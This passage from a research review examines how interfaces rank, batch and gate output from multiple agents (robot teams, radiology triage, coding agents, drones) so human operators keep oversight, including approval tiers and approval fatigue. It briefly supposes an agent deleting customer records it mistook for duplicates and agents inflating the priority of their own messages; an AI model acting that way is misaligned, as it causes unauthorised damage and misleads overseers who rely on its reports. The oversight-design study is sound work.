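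Lewis and colleagues tested part of the first explanation in a separate 2014 paper, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*. Robots that are close together share landmarks, so switching between them should require less reorientation. People with an open queue might have had an advantage because they chose nearby robots. To test this, the researchers reanalyzed the data, measuring the distance between each robot that participants selected and the previous one.

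In the first experiment, the average distance was 23.1 with the open queue and 22.7 with the forced queue, in units the paper does not specify. In the second, it was 42.6 with the open queue, 43.0 with shortest job first and 45.4 with first come. None of the differences between queues was significant, so choosing nearby robots does not explain the results. Lewis and colleagues describe the cause as unsolved.

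The analysis counted every switch, including those made to look for victims, so it could have missed a difference in the switches made for repairs. It also tested only physical distance, and two neighbouring robots may have quite different problems. The paper does not examine whether people with an open queue grouped similar repairs.

In the later unreliable-queue experiment, Chien and colleagues looked for the strategies behind participants' behaviour using a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of actions. They found fundamental differences between the queue types, which suggests that a forced queue changes how people work as well as the order of their tasks.

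Agent messages could burden operators in a similar way. An operator who reads about the reactor's cooling circuit, then a ventilation fan, then the cooling circuit again has to recall the state of the circuit twice. When two messages have about the same safety significance, a ranker could put the one about the plant system the operator is already dealing with first. This would preserve some of the benefit of free choice, although nobody has tested it on agent output.

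A flow gate that shows only the next message is also a forced queue, even though the operator decides when to open it. Listing the subject and age of every waiting message would make it more like an open queue. The robot experiments give some reason to prefer the list, but a list of agent messages takes longer to scan than a set of robot statuses, each of which fits on one coloured tile.

### Highlighting a choice or making it

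In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues first studied how people choose where to direct their attention without help. They then compared three ways of making that choice, including one in which software recommended an option and the operator decided.

Participants had eight minutes to collect up to 22 tokens from a building whose layout they did not know. They sent a robot to each token, helped the robot pick it up, and sent the robot to an exit. To help with the pick-up, they had to find a particular city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for searching camera images. Their score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

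Sixteen people did this task with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Participants with eight robots could have left two idle, but only three people used fewer robots than they had. The others tended to send too many into the building and then spent the last minute calling some back carrying nothing. They lost more robots as a result. So people who chose freely used their attention poorly, at least in an unfamiliar task under time pressure.

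To look for a better strategy, the researchers then built a simulation of the mission. It used measurements from the first study of how long people took to choose a robot and deal with it, and how robots fared when left alone. Each strategy ranked four kinds of robot that might need attention, with a separate ranking for each of the eight minutes. There are 24 possible rankings per minute, which makes about 110 billion strategies. The researchers searched for a good one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and modifies the best candidates.

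The strategy it found gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points higher if they followed this strategy.

In a second study, 12 people supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they chose which robot to deal with. Guided mode also let them choose, but highlighted the recommended robots in orange. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the software chose, although they could stop it from selecting a particular robot.

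| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the recommended strategy | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Extra time per interaction, compared with manual | – | About 0.6 s | About 1.6 s |
| Preferences | – | 8 of 12 liked it most | 8 of 12 liked it least |

Average scores were lower in automatic mode than in the other two modes, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.609). Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss. The test also appears to treat the 36 scores as coming from 36 different people, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

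The predicted improvement did not appear. Crandall and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra 1.6 seconds per interaction, which participants seem to have spent working out what was happening to a robot they had not chosen. When the researchers added this time to the simulation, its predictions matched the observed results much better.

A delay of 1.6 seconds matters more when an operator has little time to spare. In the earlier queue example, each message took one minute to handle, and the operator was busy 80% of the time. Without priority ordering, adding 1.6 seconds to every message would raise the mean wait from 4 minutes to 4.7. With priority ordering, it would raise the wait from 0.89 minutes to 0.94 for significant messages and from 4.4 to 5.3 for routine ones. Priority ordering would still be worthwhile for the significant messages. But if each message took an extra 15 seconds,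 the operator would have no spare time and the backlog would keep growing.

A small equipment change was also enough to make the simulation inaccurate. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and the time needed to find a city fell from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct the simulation for this before its predictions were usable. A small interface change could similarly distort a ranking based on how long operators take to handle agent messages.

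Participants rated their workload lower in automatic mode than in manual (p = 0.020) or guided mode (p = 0.002), but many were frustrated that automatic mode did not let them select the robot they wanted. In the second experiment by Lewis and colleagues, people were most frustrated with the open queue. Both reactions are understandable, since an open queue shows people how much they have left undone, while an automatic choice may send them to something they consider less important.

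Guided mode had little influence on what participants did, raising agreement with the recommended strategy by about ten percentage points. Nine of the 12 participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important. One ignored them because they were confusing. Several others said the highlighting had alerted them to robots they might otherwise have missed.

They may have been right to be sceptical. In the first minute, for example, the strategy gave high priority to rerouting robots that had just set off, and the researchers could not see why this would help. The highlighting came without reasons, so participants could not easily tell a good recommendation from a bad one. For agent messages, the consequence and time-left fields suggested earlier could supply those reasons.

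Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should "guide rather than dictate" attention. Their experiment is stronger evidence against dictating than for guiding, because guided mode did not improve scores either. The remaining reasons to guide are that people prefer it and that operators need to catch the software's mistakes. That need is greater in a control room, where the ranking's designers may not have foreseen an unusual disturbance.

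### When people watch the alerts instead of the map

An alert can make people react faster and still leave them with a poorer grasp of the whole situation. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, studied this at Aalborg University in Denmark. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and analysed the results of 21. (The remaining participant preferred to watch the robots without intervening.)

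The participants monitored three or six simulated robots that followed set routes on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its route. Unless the participant steered it back, it either corrected itself or stopped after six seconds. In half the trials, an orange icon beside the robot's name in a side list showed that it was drifting. In the other half, participants had to spot the drift on the map. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes.

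With six robots, people reacted to a drifting robot about 2.1 seconds sooner when they had the icons, and the median number of robots that stopped fell from two to zero. With three robots, they reacted about one second sooner. The gain in score was small: with six robots, the icons added 172 points out of a possible 9,000, or about 2%.

In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when they had the icons, they used the map mainly to steer robots back, not to monitor them. One described dealing with each warning immediately, then returning to the list to find that another robot had gone off course. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that the icons encouraged people to deal with events one after another and lose their overview. However, six participants preferred to keep relying on the map.

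The study measured the faster reactions, but its evidence that operators lost their overview is weaker. It had no eye tracker, so it relied on operators' own accounts of where they looked. It also didn't test whether they knew less about the other robots. The scoring gave them little reason to learn more, since they could do well by responding to one icon after another.

The experiment compared alerts with no alerts and did not rank the alerts. It matters for ranking because an operator who finds a message list convenient may start watching the list instead of the plant. A researcher could check for this by asking operators about a reading that no agent had mentioned. Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which would reduce the need to look back and forth. The control-room equivalent would be to mark agent messages on the plant diagram that operators already watch.

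### Moving urgent scans up the list

Triage software can move suspicious scans up a radiologist's list, as described earlier, or simply mark them. O'Neill and colleagues compared these options in a busy academic practice between September 2017 and March 2019, in a trial that accompanies Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*

The software checked head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The practice introduced it in three phases. In the first, the software reported each suspicious scan in a pop-up window on a secondary monitor. In the second, it flagged the scan in the radiologist's list. In the third, the practice also used the flag to move the scan up the list.

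Neither the pop-up nor the flag alone changed how long scans waited, after adjustment for queue length (p > 0.99). Once flagged scans moved up the list, they waited an average of 12.0 minutes, compared with 15.5 minutes for unflagged scans, according to the abstract reproduced by Aidoc, which sells such software. Waits fell most for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which would otherwise have been near the bottom of the list.

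The phases ran one after another, so other changes in the practice may have affected the results. But later research fits the same pattern. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective study by Savage and colleagues that compared a two-month period before a hospital introduced pop-up alerts for brain bleeds with a four-month period afterwards. The alerts improved neither the radiologists' accuracy nor their reporting times.

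*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) describes Momin and colleagues' systematic review of 38 studies. Software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while pop-up notifications cut it by 7.6%. These figures come from different hospitals and conditions, so the method of delivery may not explain the whole gap. For bleeding in the skull, the average time saved was 4.3 minutes, close to the difference that O'Neill and colleagues found.

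Marking scans as important had little influence in the hospital trials, much as Crandall's orange highlighting had little influence on which robots people chose. Changing the order worked because the radiologists could keep reading from the top, where the urgent scans now were.

Reordering may also have succeeded here because a radiologist finishes one scan and moves on to another patient, so there is no continuing situation to lose track of. Another possible reason is that the software examines each scan before the radiologist opens it, so it can rank scans using information the radiologist does not yet have. In the robot experiments, participants could see each robot's problem themselves, so the software had less to add.

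Like a scan, an agent message has to be opened before the operator knows how serious it is, so a ranker that has already read it could help. But as with the robots, several messages may concern one changing situation, and jumping between them could slow the operator down and make the situation harder to understand.

A ranked list that stays fully visible seems like a sensible compromise, because the most important message would be the easiest to open and an operator with a good reason could still choose another. It is more like reordering a radiologist's list than imposing a forced queue, and it doesn't rely on a label that people may ignore. However, the radiology studies measured how soon people read scans, not whether patients did better.

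### Nobody has ranked agent messages by safety significance

The robot experiments ordered work by time of arrival, time to repair or effect on a mission score. None ordered it by how much harm a delay could cause, and none used messages written by a language model. So when operators do equally well with shortest job first and with free choice, we learn little about whether listing the most dangerous message first would also match free choice.

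The radiology software came closer because it moved scans up the queue when it detected a possible dangerous condition. But each program checked for one known condition, which is a much narrower task than ranking agents' messages.

Most participants in the robot experiments were also beginners. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, none had controlled robots before, and they practised for about 15 or 20 minutes. Beginners might gain more from an imposed order because they choose badly, or gain less because they cannot tell when to trust it. Experienced operators have their own priorities and could lose more if software overrode those priorities.

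### What a better comparison would measure

Hildebrandt proposes several measures for teams of language-model agents and the people who use them. Some have rough equivalents in the robot experiments.

| Hildebrandt's measure | Closest equivalent | What the equivalent leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect relevant changes | Time to select a failed robot or one with a victim in view | How serious each change is |
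| Time to catch up | Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim, or extra time per interaction | Recovery after a long absence |
| Workload | Questionnaires after each session | How workload changes during a disturbance |
| Ability to identify the evidence behind a recommendation | None | – |
| Share of answers based on outdated information | None | – |
| Share of important points missing from summaries | None | – |

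Detection time is the most useful of these for comparing orders, but an average could mislead. Suppose a disturbance produces nine minor problems and one serious one. With one interface, the operator notices each minor problem after one minute and the serious one after ten, for an average of 1.9 minutes. With another, the operator notices each minor problem after 2.5 minutes and the serious one after one, for an average of 2.35 minutes. The second interface is much safer despite its worse average. Researchers should report detection times separately for each level of safety significance, along with the share of serious messages that operators opened too late to act on.

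Catch-up time here refers to a longer period than the few seconds of reorientation in the robot experiments. Hildebrandt suggests having an operator return to an active workroom after an absence, then testing whether they can identify the state of the plant, the unresolved issues, the sources of evidence, any outdated assumptions and the decisions people still have to make. A fast answer should count only if it is correct.

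An interface could do well on detection and badly on catch-up. A forced queue might take a returning operator straight to the most urgent message without showing them what happened while they were away, whereas a chronological list contains the whole history but may delay the urgent message. An experiment that measured only detection or only catch-up would therefore be biased towards one design.

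The measures with no equivalent for robot alarms mostly concern text. When an alarm signals that a robot's camera has failed, there is little evidence to trace and no summary that could omit the failure. For agent output, Hildebrandt recommends tracking individual claims and recording each one's source, age and uncertainty, whether anyone challenged it, and whether later summaries kept it. In a comparison of orders, the same record could show whether an operator missed a leak because the agent never reported it, a summary dropped it, the ranker placed it too low, or the operator chose something else when it was at the top of the list.

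## How do current tools for supervising AI agents order and gate output?

Many software developers supervise several language-model agents at once. A coding agent reads files, writes code, runs commands and tests the results, often for minutes or hours without help, so a developer can start a second task while the first is running. The tools for managing these agents face much the same problem as Hildebrandt's workroom. The main difference is that most coding tasks, unlike a plant disturbance, can wait for an answer.

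### How many agents people run

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex gives each agent its own thread, a separate conversation that the user can open, read and reply to. The researchers measured the highest number of agents each user had running at the same time during one week in June 2026.

About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more. These figures are each user's peak, so someone who ran five agents for a minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week. The count covers running agents, so it may leave out those that have stopped and are waiting for a reply.

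Five agents is within Hildebrandt's estimate of how many an operator can follow in normal operation, but an operator can run five agents without following them. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile can't have watched all their agents' work as it happened, because it totaled about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

### More output than anyone can read

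*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that human attention now limits what their AI agents can achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the study's finding that reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The calculation assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours is about 8.5 million tokens. Someone who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the engineering and research output.

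Much of that text is probably code or intermediate work that nobody needs to read line by line, but no ordering rule is enough when there is ten times more text than a person has time to read. The tools described below show a short line or a combined report for each agent or group of agents and show the rest only when someone opens it, so developers already work with something like a flow gate.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. At that rate, a session with 12 minutes of agent work lasts an hour. Someone with five such sessions open would have four waiting at any moment, on average, and would have to choose which to answer first.

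The 80% figure does not show how long a typical request waits, because many short pauses and one overnight pause can add up to the same share. The Codex data cannot show this either. Johnston and colleagues left pauses of more than 30 minutes out of their running times because these often meant that an agent was waiting for its user.

The waiting may not be a problem either. Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually does no harm while it waits.

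### Lists that put blocked agents first

When each agent has its own thread and there is no shared list, users have to search for the agents that need help. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool describes searching through project folders for agents that are waiting for approval, and proposes a single list of them. Another user, in *Restore the "Inbox" tab & Add Markdown Preview in Agent Manager*, asks Google to bring back an inbox that gathered new output and pending tasks in one place. The posts show that an agent's request can go unanswered because the user doesn't know about it, though two posts are too few to tell how common this is.

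Anthropic released agent view for Claude Code, its coding agent, in May 2026. The documentation describes one screen that sorts sessions into three groups: "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". Each session is listed with a name, a time and its most recent report or question. Anthropic's announcement, *Agent view in Claude Code*, suggests sending agents to the background and stepping in only when Claude needs the user. According to a blog post, *Claude Code Agent View*, sessions that need input or are ready for review stay pinned above the rest.

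This orders agents by status, which can differ sharply from ordering them by safety significance. Suppose two agents have stopped to ask questions, as in an example from Wang and colleagues. The first is writing a program for daily sales reports and asks which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The second is building a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Meanwhile, a third agent has no questions and is deleting customer records that it has mistaken for duplicates.

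The list puts the two agents with questions at the top, although they have stopped and can't make anything worse. The third agent, which can do damage, is further down under "Working". The two questions also have the same status, even though a wrong discount could lose money on every sale and a wrong time zone would only move some sales to the wrong day.

Sorting agents by status works better if dangerous actions always need approval. The third agent would then have to stop before deleting anything, and its request would appear at the top with the other two. How well the list directs attention to danger therefore depends on which actions need approval.

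Like the status panel in Hildebrandt's wiki, the list can also reveal an agent that has gone silent.

### Results that arrive together

Some tools put a main agent between the user and the agents doing the work. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) explains that a main agent in Codex can start several specialised agents in parallel and collect their results in one response. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a larger version in which Codex starts one agent for each row of a spreadsheet. The agents all return their results in the same format, and Codex combines them.

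The user gets one report instead of dozens, but may have to wait for the slowest agent. If five agents finish after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 minutes, the user sees a serious finding by the first agent 18 minutes late unless the main agent passes it on early. Codex's limit on running time caps this delay. The shared format makes results easy to compare, but an unexpected danger may not fit any of its fields, so a designer would need to add a field for warnings.

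Other information appears only when the user asks for it. Anthropic documents a Claude Code command that lists automated workflows, the phase each has reached and how many of its agents have finished. These measures of progress do not distinguish an agent that finished with an alarming result from one that found nothing.

### Priority labels

A few tools do label messages by importance. OpenAgents (2026), which makes a shared workspace for agents, describes an inbox that shows each notification's priority, as set by the agent that sent it. In the company's example, an agent reports that it has finished an analysis and found 47 anomalies, and marks the message as high priority. The label does not show what the anomalies are or whether they are dangerous. Agents that rate their own work may also inflate priorities, as described earlier. Notifications expire after seven days, so an overlooked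 warning would then leave the inbox.

AgentValet's *notifications inbox* shows a severity badge on the reports that agents file about themselves, with four levels from "info" to "critical". The documentation recommends checking the inbox to see whether anything has happened, and using separate pages to approve requests and deal with reports. The levels resemble those in software logs, which usually describe how badly a program has failed, but an agent can run without errors and still reach a dangerous conclusion.

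Some Anthropic employees have built their own agent to triage requests from other agents. Hochstein quotes an engineer who explains why people might want one by comparing the agents to someone who asks for help opening a juice box "with the same level of concern" as someone with a bleeding finger. This is one person's experience, but it concerns real messages from language-model agents and supports Hildebrandt's suspicion that a message's tone is a poor guide to its importance.

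Hochstein's explanation is that the agents have no good model of what the engineer is trying to do, so they cannot judge when a request deserves an interruption. The idea comes from a paper on human-agent teamwork by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, written more than twenty years ago. A triage agent would have the same weakness if it had no information about what its user was working on. It could compare requests with each other, but not with the task they would interrupt.

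Managing agents also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agent management rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Some of this work may save attention later, but someone has to build a triage agent and check its ranking.

The designs so far compare as follows.

| Design | What guides the user's choice | When output arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threads | The user's own judgement | On request |
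| Claude Code's agent view | Status, with blocked agents near the top | Status as it changes, details on request |
| Codex with a main agent | The main agent's report | In one batch |
| OpenAgents' inbox | A priority set by the sender | Notification at once, details on request |
| AgentValet's inbox | Type of item and a severity badge | On request |

As their makers describe them, none of these tools estimates how much harm would follow if the user did not act in time. When they order output automatically, the order mostly depends on what is stopping an agent from continuing. That suits a company that wants its agents to finish more work, but a control room needs a different order. The priority and severity labels come closer to what a control room needs, although their meaning depends on how each agent uses them.

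### An agent that triages alarms

On-call software engineers respond to alarms about failing services, which is closer to control-room work. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that a model's responses were stalling, and the monitoring software opened a ticket. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had added a diagnosis, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step to the ticket. The engineer read them and replied with one sentence.

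This is batched delivery for a single alarm, in which the engineer sees one finished brief instead of a stream of partial findings. A security operations centre, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on a computer network, could do the same. In either setting, the brief may make a wrong diagnosis look settled, because the reader did not see the evidence accumulate.

The alarm opened the ticket without the agent's help, so a failure of the agent would have delayed the diagnosis without hiding the problem. In a control room, 14 minutes is too long for a problem that needs action within ten, so an urgent alarm would have to reach the operator before the brief was ready. The account comes from the team that built the system, and one success does not show how often the system's diagnoses are right.

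### Which actions should need approval?

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software, only read information. The agent can make these calls freely, and the team can require approval for the rest. A finer scheme uses three tiers, in which the agent carries out low-risk actions silently, notifies someone when it carries out medium-risk actions, and waits for approval before high-risk actions.

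One way to set the tiers is to compare the harm that a review would prevent with the harm done by waiting for it. Horvitz and colleagues proposed a similar rule for email alerts. In an invented example, a service is failing and each minute of delay does 0.5 points of harm. An engineer takes ten minutes on average to answer a request, and the interruption does another point of harm, so each approval does 6 points of harm on average.

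| Action | Chance of a mistake | Harm from a mistake | Expected harm without review | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error logs | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | Proceed |
| Restart one of ten servers | 5% | 20 | 1 | Proceed and notify |
| Send all traffic to another data centre | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Wait for approval |

The agent first reads the logs without notifying anyone. It finds signs in them that one server is faulty, so it restarts the server and adds a line to the engineer's activity feed. Reading that line takes perhaps 0.3 points of the engineer's attention. If it lets the engineer undo a mistaken restart in time to avoid, say, 80% of the harm, the notification prevents 0.8 points of harm on average and is worth sending. It would be useless if the engineer checked the feed only after the damage was done.

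The restart does not help, and the agent now proposes moving all the traffic. It sends a request with the proposed action, the evidence for it, the risks, and what will happen if nobody answers. The traffic stays where it is until the engineer decides. Waiting prolongs the failure, so the request should go to the engineer's phone instead of the activity feed.

The right tier for an action can change with the situation. Restarting one of ten servers is a moderate risk while the other nine are working, but a serious risk if it is the only one still running. Software that assigns tiers by command name would treat both cases alike. To distinguish them, the software has to check the state of the system just before the agent acts, much as a flow gate has to check that a waiting message is still true. If the software puts an action in too low a tier, nobody is asked to approve it, just as a misranked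 message stays behind a closed gate.

### When requests multiply

A person who receives many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless, may develop approval fatigue and start to approve them without reading them properly. Somarouthu's figure for read-only calls gives a sense of how much a tiered scheme could help. Suppose an engineer has 30 minutes a day for reviews and the agents make 1,000 tool calls a day. If every call needed approval, the engineer would have 1.8 seconds for each. If only the 3.1% that do more than read needed approval, the engineer would have almost a minute for each of the 31 requests. If only six of those were high-risk and needed approval, and the rest produced notifications, the engineer would have five minutes for each request, less the time spent on notifications.

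Those minutes matter because an approval gate prevents harm only when the reviewer catches the mistake. The table assumed that the engineer would catch every mistake, so requiring approval to move the traffic replaced 50 points of expected harm with 6 points of delay and interruption. If a tired engineer caught only one mistake in ten, approval would prevent 5 points of harm and still add 6 points of delay and interruption. In this example, the engineer has to catch at least 12% of mistakes for the gate to be worthwhile.

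Without the gate, the agent would still do 50 points of expected harm by acting alone. It would be better to send the engineer fewer requests or to stop the agent from taking such actions at all.

Approval fatigue is hard to detect from approval rates. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The time spent on each request and the share of harmful requests rejected are more informative. The finding that Claude sessions spend 80% of their time waiting doesn't help, since that figure would be the same whether people studied each request or approved it at a glance after a long absence.

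Research in other settings gives reasons to expect fatigue. Operators learn to discount alarms that rarely signal a real problem, and the people in Yeh and colleagues' experiment often missed the rare nuclear device even though they knew it mattered most. An approval request holds the action until someone responds, but that person can still respond without thinking.

### Confirming what drones do

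The same kind of approval is now part of systems that control vehicles. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype in which one operator directs several drones through five language-model agents. The prototype draws on two projects, one on search and rescue and firefighting, and the other on routine monitoring of sites such as power plants. They have demonstrated it with real drones and ground vehicles.

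Suppose the operator types an instruction to move drone 5 to the main building. The Coordinator Agent interprets the instruction and divides the job among the other agents. The Spatial Agent finds the building on a map, and the Swarm Agent prepares the movement. The command goes to the drone's control software only after the operator previews and confirms the plan. Afterwards, the Summarizer Agent reports what happened. A fifth agent, the Events Agent, keeps track of scheduled tasks and raises them at the right time.

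The Summarizer's reports go to both the operator and the system's memory, so that the system can interpret a later command such as "now move it to the nearest safe landing zone". If a report named the wrong drone, the Coordinator might repeat that mistake in the next plan. If the preview clearly shows which drone will move, the operator has a chance to notice the mistake.

Every drone movement needs confirmation, whether the drone is repositioning over an empty field or flying close to a rescue worker. This is simple and cautious with one or two drones, but a larger fleet would produce many more confirmations, and the risky ones would look much like the others. Merritt and colleagues hope that one operator will eventually supervise a whole fleet, with the drones handling routine progress alone, which would require some form of tiering. None of the five agents is assigned to rank what the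 operator sees, although the paper lists help with selective attention among the main opportunities for such systems.

Waiting for confirmation is also less safe for drones in flight than for an agent on a developer's computer. One of the paper's examples is an instruction to return all drones to base at 18:00. If the system asked for confirmation at 18:00 and the operator was busy, the drones would stay in the air and drain their batteries. A designer could have the operator confirm the return when scheduling it, or let the drones land without approval when their batteries run low. A control room that let its agents act would need a similar decision for each action, because doing nothing can be dangerous in a running plant.

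Merritt and colleagues also warn that strong alerts can narrow an operator's attention. Some participants in co-author Bahodi's earlier study of drifting robots described this effect. Merritt and colleagues propose testing both whether the drones complete the mission and whether operators keep an overview of it. Their position paper has no data on how often operators confirm a plan, reject one or miss an error in the preview.
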